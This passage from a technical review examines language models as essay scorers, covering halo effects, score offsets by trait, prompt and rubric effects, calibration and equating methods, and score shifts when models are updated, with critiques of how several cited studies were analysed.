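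The comparison favours people over the models, because the human raters in the table come from the same 12 who produced the reference. Even if raters' profiles were pure noise, one rater's profile would correlate at about .29 with the average of all 12, because it is part of that average, and the average of three raters' profiles would correlate at .50. Some of the improvement from one rater to three may therefore come from this overlap.

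Luck could also have raised every grader's scores. Bannò and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each grader its best result on each trait, and each result depends on only 13 to 28 essays with the weakness or strength being scored. If 20 essays have a weakness, a grader that correctly flags one of them and flags no other essays scores 21. GPT-4.1's score of 45 for weaknesses in logicality comes from three correct flags.

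The reference profiles are also fragile. They depend on the variance that the trait references do not share with the holistic reference, which is only about 1% to 5% for the three traits in the correlation table. The method would flag roughly a sixth of essays at each end even if the differences between a writer's trait scores were random.

Some of the results by trait are large enough to take seriously. The models scored 65 to 74 for finding writers whose complexity was a relative strength, compared with 42 for one rater and 56 for three. GPT-4.1 found eight of the 22 writers with this strength and flagged no one wrongly. But for finding weaknesses in accuracy, which covers errors in grammar and vocabulary, the models scored only 17 to 25, compared with 26 for one rater and 45 for three. This matters because models often mark language harshly. Correcting a low grammar average would bring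 a model's scores closer to the human scale, but these results suggest the model might still fail to identify the students who have a particular problem with grammar.

### Halo in machine and human scores

Sunkavalli tried to measure halo directly, using the twelve models' competency scores on the ENEM essays. Raw correlations between trait scores are no use for this, because they also contain real overlap. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a many-facet Rasch model and kept the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. The measure of halo for grader *j* is the average correlation between its standardised residuals *e* on every pair of the *K* traits:

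$$H_j=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\text{corr}(e_{jk},e_{jl})$$

This correlation is positive if a grader who scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted.

The models' halo values on ENEM averaged .264 and ranged from .15 to .49. Halo had no obvious link to severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest model, had a halo of .20, while Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient one, had .38.

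For a human comparison, Sunkavalli used the trained raters who scored traits on ASAP Tasks 7 and 8. The raters' values ranged from .00 to .07 on Task 7 and were .26 on Task 8, with a pooled figure of .148. The models' average exceeded the pooled figure by .116, just over Sunkavalli's margin of .10. But the comparison was between Portuguese exam essays and American school essays scored on different traits, and the human figures varied widely between the two tasks.

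Sunkavalli then had 11 models score the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one Rasch model per task to the human and machine scores together, and the result reversed.

| | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP Task 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| ASAP Task 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No model showed more halo than the higher of the two human raters on either task. On Task 8, Amazon's Nova Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B fell between the two raters, and the other nine models fell below both. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained raters, and treats this check as replacing the first comparison.

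However, the joint analysis doesn't show that models have less halo than people. The same human scores gave halo values of .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone and .36 to .59 when models were included. The likely reason is that 11 of the 13 graders in the joint analysis were machines, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected the machines' scores. A human who rated an essay higher overall than the machines did would have positive residuals on every trait, which the measure counts as halo. Halo shared by all the models would become part of the essay's estimated quality and disappear from their residuals. The joint analysis may therefore overstate halo in people and understate it in models.

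Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second check was unplanned. It followed a reviewer's objection to the first result, and Sunkavalli admits that it might not have happened if that result had been different. A planned replication on the same essays would be more convincing, particularly with equal numbers of human and machine graders.

### Looking inside the models

*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined the internal activity of 25 small open-weight models as they scored responses to BESTEP, an English test for university students in Taiwan. A language model damaged 26 strong responses on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or cohesion, producing 104 versions. Two trained raters correctly identified the damaged criterion in all of them. The study defined a "direction" for each criterion as the average difference in a model's internal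 activity between the original and damaged versions.

On the two longer tasks, these directions were partly distinct. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was .49 between grammar and vocabulary and −.10 between grammar and the relevance of the argument. Huang and colleagues then added a direction to the model's activity while it scored a damaged response. When the grammar was damaged, adding the grammar direction raised the score, but adding the vocabulary direction raised it almost as much. Across all criteria, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a non-matching one, or about 2% of its effect.

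Huang and colleagues interpret this as one shared control instead of separate ones. But they measured the effect only on an overall score, and a grader that judged traits separately and added them up could behave in much the same way, since better vocabulary would raise its total even if the grammar stayed bad. This alternative is somewhat less likely because the responses came from strong originals, so their undamaged traits had less room to improve, but a test on separate trait scores would be clearer. The study also used base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and their scores had a median correlation of only .41 with the human ones. Without human trait scores for these responses, Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models merge criteria that people keep apart or reproduce the halo in human scoring.

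### Summaries and social media comments

Evidence from outside essay scoring suggests that models can distinguish between criteria. SummEval is a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that experts and crowd workers rated for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The experts distinguished the four criteria, while the crowd workers rated them almost interchangeably. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 that were active mainly on good or mainly on bad summaries. When they selected features for the same criterion from two halves of the data, the overlap averaged .86 for Gemma and .83 for Qwen, compared with .62 and .40 for different criteria. The relationships between the models' scores on the four criteria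 were also closer to the experts' pattern than to the crowd workers', though neither model grouped the criteria as the experts did.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the Rasch study of SummEval, supports the same conclusion, although it was not designed to measure halo. It covers 17 open-weight models and counts a rating as hard if the graders' scores are further than usual from the Rasch model's predictions. For the language models, 75% of consistency ratings were hard but only 35% of coherence ratings. For people, the figures were 51% and 57%. If the language models had given each summary the same score on all four criteria, their two percentages would have been equal. Halo alone therefore can't explain their scores, but the percentages don't show how much halo there was.

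A model that can distinguish a criterion may still score it poorly. In Haldar and colleagues' study, both models' fluency scores had negative agreement with the experts' (Krippendorff's alpha of −.42 and −.11), but a simple statistical model trained on expert ratings reached .56 and .60 using the same models' internal features. Haldar and colleagues point out that their fluency rubric penalised formatting problems and that all the summaries were in lower case. The models may therefore have marked down nearly every summary, which would be an offset on a single trait, much like the harsh language scores on essays. An offset probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because applying the same statistical adjustment to the models' reported scores did not close it.

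A model's judgement on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the request, even when the text stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference". Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found a related effect when nine models rated social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed how severely four of the models rated the comments.

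The nine models and the human raters ranked the comments similarly, and their overall measurements correlated at .92. But relative to their general severity, all nine models were more likely than people to apply the overall label of hate speech, and most were less likely to agree that a comment dehumanised its target or called for violence or genocide. Estimating the offset on the overall label from those specific questions would therefore have given the wrong direction.

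## Experiments that try to remove offsets

Researchers have tried to remove offsets before scoring, by changing the grader's instructions, and afterwards, by adjusting the scores. New instructions can make a grader harsher or more lenient, and it is hard to predict which. Adjusting scores against a set of human-scored essays corrects the average more reliably, but it can't correct the grader's misjudgments of individual essays.

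### Trait names or the full rubric

Kucia and colleagues tested the short prompt described earlier and the full rubric text, which describes each score level. The table shows how adding the rubric text changed Llama 3.1 70B's scores. Each cell gives the short-prompt figure followed by the full-rubric figure, and the last column is estimated with the QWK formula given earlier.

| Collection and trait | Offset | QWK | Implied correlation |
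|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 holistic | −0.39 / −0.05 | .53 / .60 | .62 / .61 |
| ELLIPSE cohesion | −0.12 / −0.55 | .57 / .41 | .59 / .59 |
| ELLIPSE syntax | −0.48 / −0.73 | .41 / .27 | .55 / .49 |
| ELLIPSE vocabulary | −0.55 / −0.67 | .28 / .24 | .44 / .47 |
| ELLIPSE phraseology | −0.74 / −1.07 | .25 / .13 | .47 / .44 |
| ELLIPSE conventions | −1.05 / −1.03 | .22 / .20 | .52 / .54 |
| ELLIPSE grammar | −1.04 / −0.95 | .20 / .16 | .50 / .48 |
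| DREsS language | −0.50 / −0.62 | .46 / .41 | .56 / .56 |
| DREsS organisation | −0.24 / −0.40 | .39 / .36 | .42 / .41 |
| DREsS content | +0.18 / +0.02 | .39 / .41 | .42 / .43 |

The full rubric raised QWK on the holistic task and on DREsS content, and lowered it on the other eight traits. Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better for trait scoring. But the implied correlations barely changed, so the rubric text mostly changed how the model used the scale rather than how it ranked the essays. On cohesion, for example, QWK fell from .57 to .41 because the model gave lower scores.

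Grammar is unusual because its QWK fell even though its offset shrank. With the full rubric, the standard deviation of the model's grammar scores dropped from 0.54 to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the human scores. The average error fell from 1.06 to 0.95 points, and exact agreement rose from 7.3% to 12.5%. A school that wanted grammar scores closer to its teachers' would therefore prefer the full rubric, although the short prompt had the higher QWK.

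The results for the other four models only partly support the advice about short prompts. On DREsS, all five models became harsher on average with the full rubric, and their QWKs fell. On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 405B and both GPT-OSS models became slightly less harsh. On the holistic task, the full rubric helped every model and reduced GPT-OSS 120B's offset from −1.47 to −0.68.

Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. The level descriptions could also have set a higher standard than the model would have applied without them. Giving the model one trait's description at a time would help separate these explanations, but the study did not test this.

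### Prompt effects differ between models

In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score 12,100 essays by learners of English with a 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, either rubric produced higher agreement with the experts (QWK) than no rubric, but the full version's gain over the summary was either below .01 or not significant. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave higher scores as the rubric became more detailed, and its agreement with the experts fell. Rubric text had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 70B, making it harsher on most traits. The human scores had only three levels (low, medium and high), so the test would have missed smaller shifts in severity.

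Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, varied three parts of the prompt at once. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave overall marks to 153 undergraduate essays under all 27 combinations of these options:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Information about marks:** none, the usual distribution of marks, or the distribution plus a warning that language models avoid extreme scores.
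- **Method:** give a mark directly, assess three aspects of the essay before giving one mark, or choose a grade band and then a mark within it.

The criteria explained 57% of the variation in Gemini's accuracy between prompts but had no significant effect on the other two models. The method had the largest effect on accuracy for GPT-5.4 (35%) and Claude (32%), and the information about marks also affected Claude's accuracy (24%). These percentages are very uncertain because there were only 27 prompts per model. The interval for GPT-5.4's 35% runs from 8% to 60%.

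At each of the three universities, the worst combination of model and prompt had a typical error (root mean squared error) 3.8 to 5.1 marks larger than the best, and was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. Corsi and colleagues warn that these gaps are probably overstated, because they picked the best and worst combinations using the same essays on which they measured the errors. The gaps also reflect differences between models as well as prompts. At two universities, the best result came from Gemini and the worst from Claude, so a school that had already chosen a model might gain less from changing its prompt.

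Assessing separate aspects first did not produce the best result at any of the universities. But the study reports total error, not offset, so it can't show whether a prompt made a model less harsh or better at ranking. It also has no trait scores.

Lowering a model's temperature setting, which makes its answers less random, does not fix the offset either. When Sunkavalli reduced it from 0.7 to 0, no model's average ENEM score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

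### Finding evidence before scoring

Another approach makes the model look for evidence before it gives a score. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, splits the work into two requests. In the first, the model fills in a form based on the rubric. For a science question about an experiment on stretching plastic, the form records whether the student drew a valid conclusion and lists the improvements the student suggested. In the second, the model scores the answer, given the form and the rubric.

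On the persuasive letters of ASAP Task 1, this raised QWK from .25 to .34 for GPT-4o, from .14 to .19 for Llama 3.1 8B and from .43 to .58 for Llama 3.1 70B. Pearson correlations rose by .05 to .09. Rank correlations rose for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B but fell from .30 to .27 for Llama 3.1 8B. Exact agreement rose from 34% to 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but fell from 28.0% to 26.9% for GPT-4o, which the paper's text misreports as a rise of 26.9%.

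Wang and colleagues don't report offsets, but their other figures put an upper limit on the offsets' size. For Llama 3.1 70B, the offset was at most about 0.81 points in either direction with direct scoring, and at most about 0.47 with the form. The form may therefore have reduced the offset, although the actual values could be well below these limits.

The benefit did not carry over reliably to other essays. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested AutoSCORE with four models. On DREsS totals, it did worse than direct scoring with all four, and GPT-4o's QWK fell from .28 to .16. On ASAP 2.0, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's QWK from .20 to .35, made little difference to GPT-4o mini and slightly hurt the other two. People write the form by hand for each rubric, so some of the difference may come from how well each team designed its forms.

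Hong and colleagues propose a method that scores essays with a fixed checklist, requires evidence from the essay for each decision, and then adjusts the results using 200 human-scored essays. With GPT-4o mini on ASAP 2.0, direct scoring had a QWK of .46. Adjusting the direct scores raised it to .54, and the full method reached .71. However, the adjustment had more information to fit in the full method because it used several trait scores instead of one. Removing the evidence requirement lowered QWK from .71 to .68, with a standard error of .04, so it is unclear how much the evidence contributed.

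Neither paper reports results by trait, but *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does. Its method gives the model a human-scored example at each score level of the trait it is judging, along with an argument for the essay's strengths and one for its weaknesses. On the stories in ASAP Task 7, GPT-5 reached a QWK of .75 for ideas, above the .69 between two human raters, but only .19 for conventions, compared with .57 between the raters. Agreement on conventions was not low in every test, since the same method with GPT-4o reached .62 on Task 8.

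Keramati and colleagues suggest that arguing about strengths and weaknesses makes the model more likely to judge the essay as a whole instead of counting errors. The low agreement on conventions could also come from harsh scoring that the examples did not correct, but QWK alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One request per trait

When a model gives all its trait scores in one answer, each score can influence the others. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score 125 ENEM essays on one competency per request. Median halo, measured as before, fell from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six models. This test was exploratory because Sunkavalli added it after the planned analyses.

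Reducing halo does not necessarily improve agreement with human scores. The human ENEM scores had a halo of .48 on the same kind of measure, so separate requests moved the models' halo further from the human level. That could be an improvement if the human figure reflects careless scoring, but a school comparing the new trait scores with these human scores might see lower agreement. Sunkavalli does not report whether separate requests changed the models' offsets or their agreement with the human trait scores.

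On other tasks, scores can change when a model rates several skills in one request instead of separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared the two methods on answers to general instructions, rated from 1 to 5 on three skills. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave the same score both ways 70% of the time, and all three scores matched for 41% of the answers. Repeated runs of the same request agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation can't explain the differences.

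The paper uses the separate scores as the standard because they are stable, but stable scores can still be too low. A school should therefore measure offsets with the request format it plans to use, because an offset measured on joint scores may not apply to separate ones.

### Three ways to calibrate

Calibration leaves the grader alone and adjusts its scores, using a set of essays that people have also scored. The simplest method subtracts the mean offset *b* in that set from every machine score:

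$$m' = m-b$$

Linear equating also corrects the spread, by giving the machine scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores:

$$m' = \bar h+\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}(m-\bar m)$$

Equipercentile equating matches ranks. If a machine score of 3 is higher than 70% of the machine's scores, it becomes the score that is higher than 70% of the human scores. With $F_m$ and $F_h$ as the shares of machine and human scores at or below a given value,

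$$m' = F_h^{-1}\big(F_m(m)\big)$$

Subtracting one constant can fail when the machine compresses the scale. In an invented example, a teacher gives five students language scores from 1 to 5. The machine ranks the students in the same order but uses a narrower range of scores, and its offset is −0.5. The correction adds 0.5 to every score, which leaves the range just as narrow.

| Teacher's score | Machine score | Error before | Corrected score | Error after |
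|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

The average is now correct, but the strongest student's score is still one point too low. The weakest student's score was half a point too high and is now one point too high. Linear equating would double each score's distance from the mean and reproduce the teacher's scores exactly.

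This works so well only because the machine ranks the essays perfectly. If one machine score had been off by half a point, doubling the distances would have turned that error into a full point. Rangel and Davalos saw this trade-off on ASAP 2.0 when they used 100 human-scored essays to set new boundaries between one model's scores. The share of the best essays (human scores of 5 or 6) that got the matching score rose from 9% to 53%. But the share of essays with an error of two points or more also rose, from 7% to 20%, and QWK fell from .575 to .538. A model that gives only whole numbers from 1 to 6 leaves few places to put a boundary, and even with 400 essays QWK reached only .601.

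Adding information helped much more than moving boundaries. When Rangel and Davalos combined the average score of three models with essay length, QWK reached .758 with 100 human-scored essays, and errors of two points or more fell to 3%. But they advise against using length in high-stakes decisions because it could reward students for writing more rather than better.

### Results on the Brazilian essays

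Sunkavalli tested the three calibration methods on ENEM essays that were not used to set the adjustment. The figures are root mean squared errors on the 0-to-1,000 scale, averaged over the models, with 100 essays used for calibration.

| Adjustment | Error on new essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 178 |

The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the human average would produce an error of about 180. The unadjusted models had larger errors. Even with the best adjustment, their error was only about 14% below 180, partly because the website scores they were compared with are unreliable.

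Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, meaning that the adjustment followed the quirks of the calibration essays too closely. But matching the human spread would produce an error of about this size even with unlimited calibration essays. If the correlation between machine and human scores is *r*, the error after matching the mean and spread is

$$\sigma_h\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

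With the models' average correlation of about .515, that is 177 points. Regression, which picks the straight line with the smallest squared error, gives

$$\sigma_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

or 154 points. The result labelled linear equating is therefore probably a regression. That matters because regression shrinks the spread of the scores when the correlation is low. Here, the adjusted scores would have a standard deviation of about 93 points, roughly half the human one. The most accurate adjustment on average would be a poor choice for picking out the best essays.

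Calibration had a much larger effect on pass/fail decisions. Judged against the human scores, Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays 148 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Subtracting the offset cut wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes to 16%, so the model still misclassified 26% of the essays. Linear adjustment gave the same result, and equipercentile equating gave 14% wrong fails and 14% wrong passes.

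Two trained people scored every essay in ASAP Task 1. Sunkavalli used the second person's scores as the standard and 4 out of 6 as the pass mark. The uncalibrated models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the first person wrongly failed 4%. Both comparisons use the same standard, so most of the gap must come from the models.

### Correcting the total leaves the profile wrong

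All these ENEM adjustments apply to totals. Suppose a grader's offsets are +0.3 for content, 0 for organisation and −0.9 for language. If a teacher would give a student 3 on each trait, the grader gives 3.3, 3.0 and 2.1, a total of 8.4 instead of 9. Adding 0.6 corrects the total, but the student's report still shows language as the weak point.

Sharing the correction equally between the traits would produce scores of 3.5, 3.2 and 2.3, which would make the content score worse and leave language 0.7 points too low. The school would instead have to subtract 0.3 from content and add 0.9 to language, and it would need human trait scores to find those numbers.

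### Can five essays reveal an offset?

Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting offsets with small sets of human-scored essays, though they did not test such corrections on new essays. They support the advice with a search for the smallest number of essays that reveals an offset. The search starts with five essays and draws 10,000 random samples from them with replacement. It repeats this with five more essays each time until the middle 95% of the sample averages excludes zero.

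On ELLIPSE, the median over all models, traits and prompts was five essays. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt. The two detection figures come from the two subsets of each collection, and the last three columns are calculated from the published QWKs, offsets and standard deviations.

| Trait | Offset | Essays until detection | SD of machine minus human | 95% margin with five essays | Essays needed for ±0.1 |
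|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE grammar | −1.04 | 5 and 5 | 0.63 | ±0.55 | 150 |
| ELLIPSE cohesion | −0.12 | 70 and 85 | 0.56 | ±0.49 | 120 |
| DREsS language | −0.50 | 10 and 20 | 0.71 | ±0.62 | 190 |
| DREsS organisation | −0.24 | 25 and 525 | 0.92 | ±0.81 | 330 |
| DREsS content | +0.18 | 95 and 100 | 0.94 | ±0.82 | 340 |

The model scores grammar so harshly and consistently that five essays are usually enough to detect the offset, but not to measure it precisely. If five essays gave an estimate of −1.04, the true offset could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to −1.6. That range assumes the school already knows how much the differences vary from essay to essay. If it has to estimate this from the same five essays, the margin grows to about ±0.78.

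The search is also biased towards small numbers of essays, because it stops at the first success. Suppose there is no true offset and each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The first five differences will all have the same sign one time in 16, and then every sample average will have that sign too, so the search will report an offset immediately. Otherwise it tests again at 10 essays, 15 essays and so on. Even if the test at each step had a true false-positive rate of 5%, checking 20 times on the way to 100 essays would produce a false alarm about a quarter of the time. When there is a real but small offset, the search tends to stop when the estimate happens to be too large.

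Whether a small sample is good enough depends on the size of the offset. Subtracting an estimate based on *n* essays leaves an expected squared error of $\sigma_d^2/n$ in the average, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Making no correction leaves $b^2$. The correction therefore helps, on average, only if

$$n > \frac{\sigma_d^2}{b^2}$$

One essay is enough to meet this condition for grammar. Content in DREsS needs about 27, so a school that corrected content scores using five essays would probably make its average worse.

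In the ENEM results, a small calibration set reduced the error on individual essays nearly as much as a large one, but it gave a much less precise estimate of the offset. After a mean-offset correction, the error on individual essays was 167 points with 10 calibration essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The gain is small because most of this error comes from the model mis-scoring individual essays. The margin of error on the estimated offset, however, is about ±100 points with 10 essays and ±31 with 100. This matters to a school that compares class averages or applies a pass mark, because an error in the offset shifts every student's score by the same amount.

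These margins don't cover the severity of the people who score the calibration essays, which a larger set can't correct.

### Model updates make stored corrections wrong

A correction also goes out of date when the model changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 ENEM essays. A positive shift means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
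|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56 points below the human reference, so a school using it could correct for the offset by adding 56 points to every score. Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below the reference. If the school switched to Sonnet 4.6 and kept the old correction, its scores would be 133 points too low, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and students' writing would appear to have declined sharply.

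The shifts have no consistent direction, even within one model family, so a school can't use one shift to predict the next. Sunkavalli ran all the models through one hosting platform, and some of the differences may come from the platform's software instead of the models.

Scoring the same essays with both versions is a cheap way to detect a shift. The school doesn't need new human scores, because the human score of each essay cancels out of the comparison:

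$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}}+\overline{m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{old}}}$$

In Sunkavalli's simulations, a sample of 20 essays was enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Recalibrating on 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of cases.

Checking only the total can miss other changes in a model's scoring. An update could make a model harsher on language and more lenient on content without changing the total, and Sunkavalli's published shifts don't show whether this happened. Agreement with human scores can also fall without any change in the model's offset. In Rangel and Davalos's test, GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3 had nearly identical offsets (+0.10 and +0.11), but QWK fell from .60 to .50.

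Comparing versions also requires access to the old one. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4, so the model could not score the English essays. A school that lost access to an old model could still compare its scores with the new model's if the school had saved both the scores and the essays.
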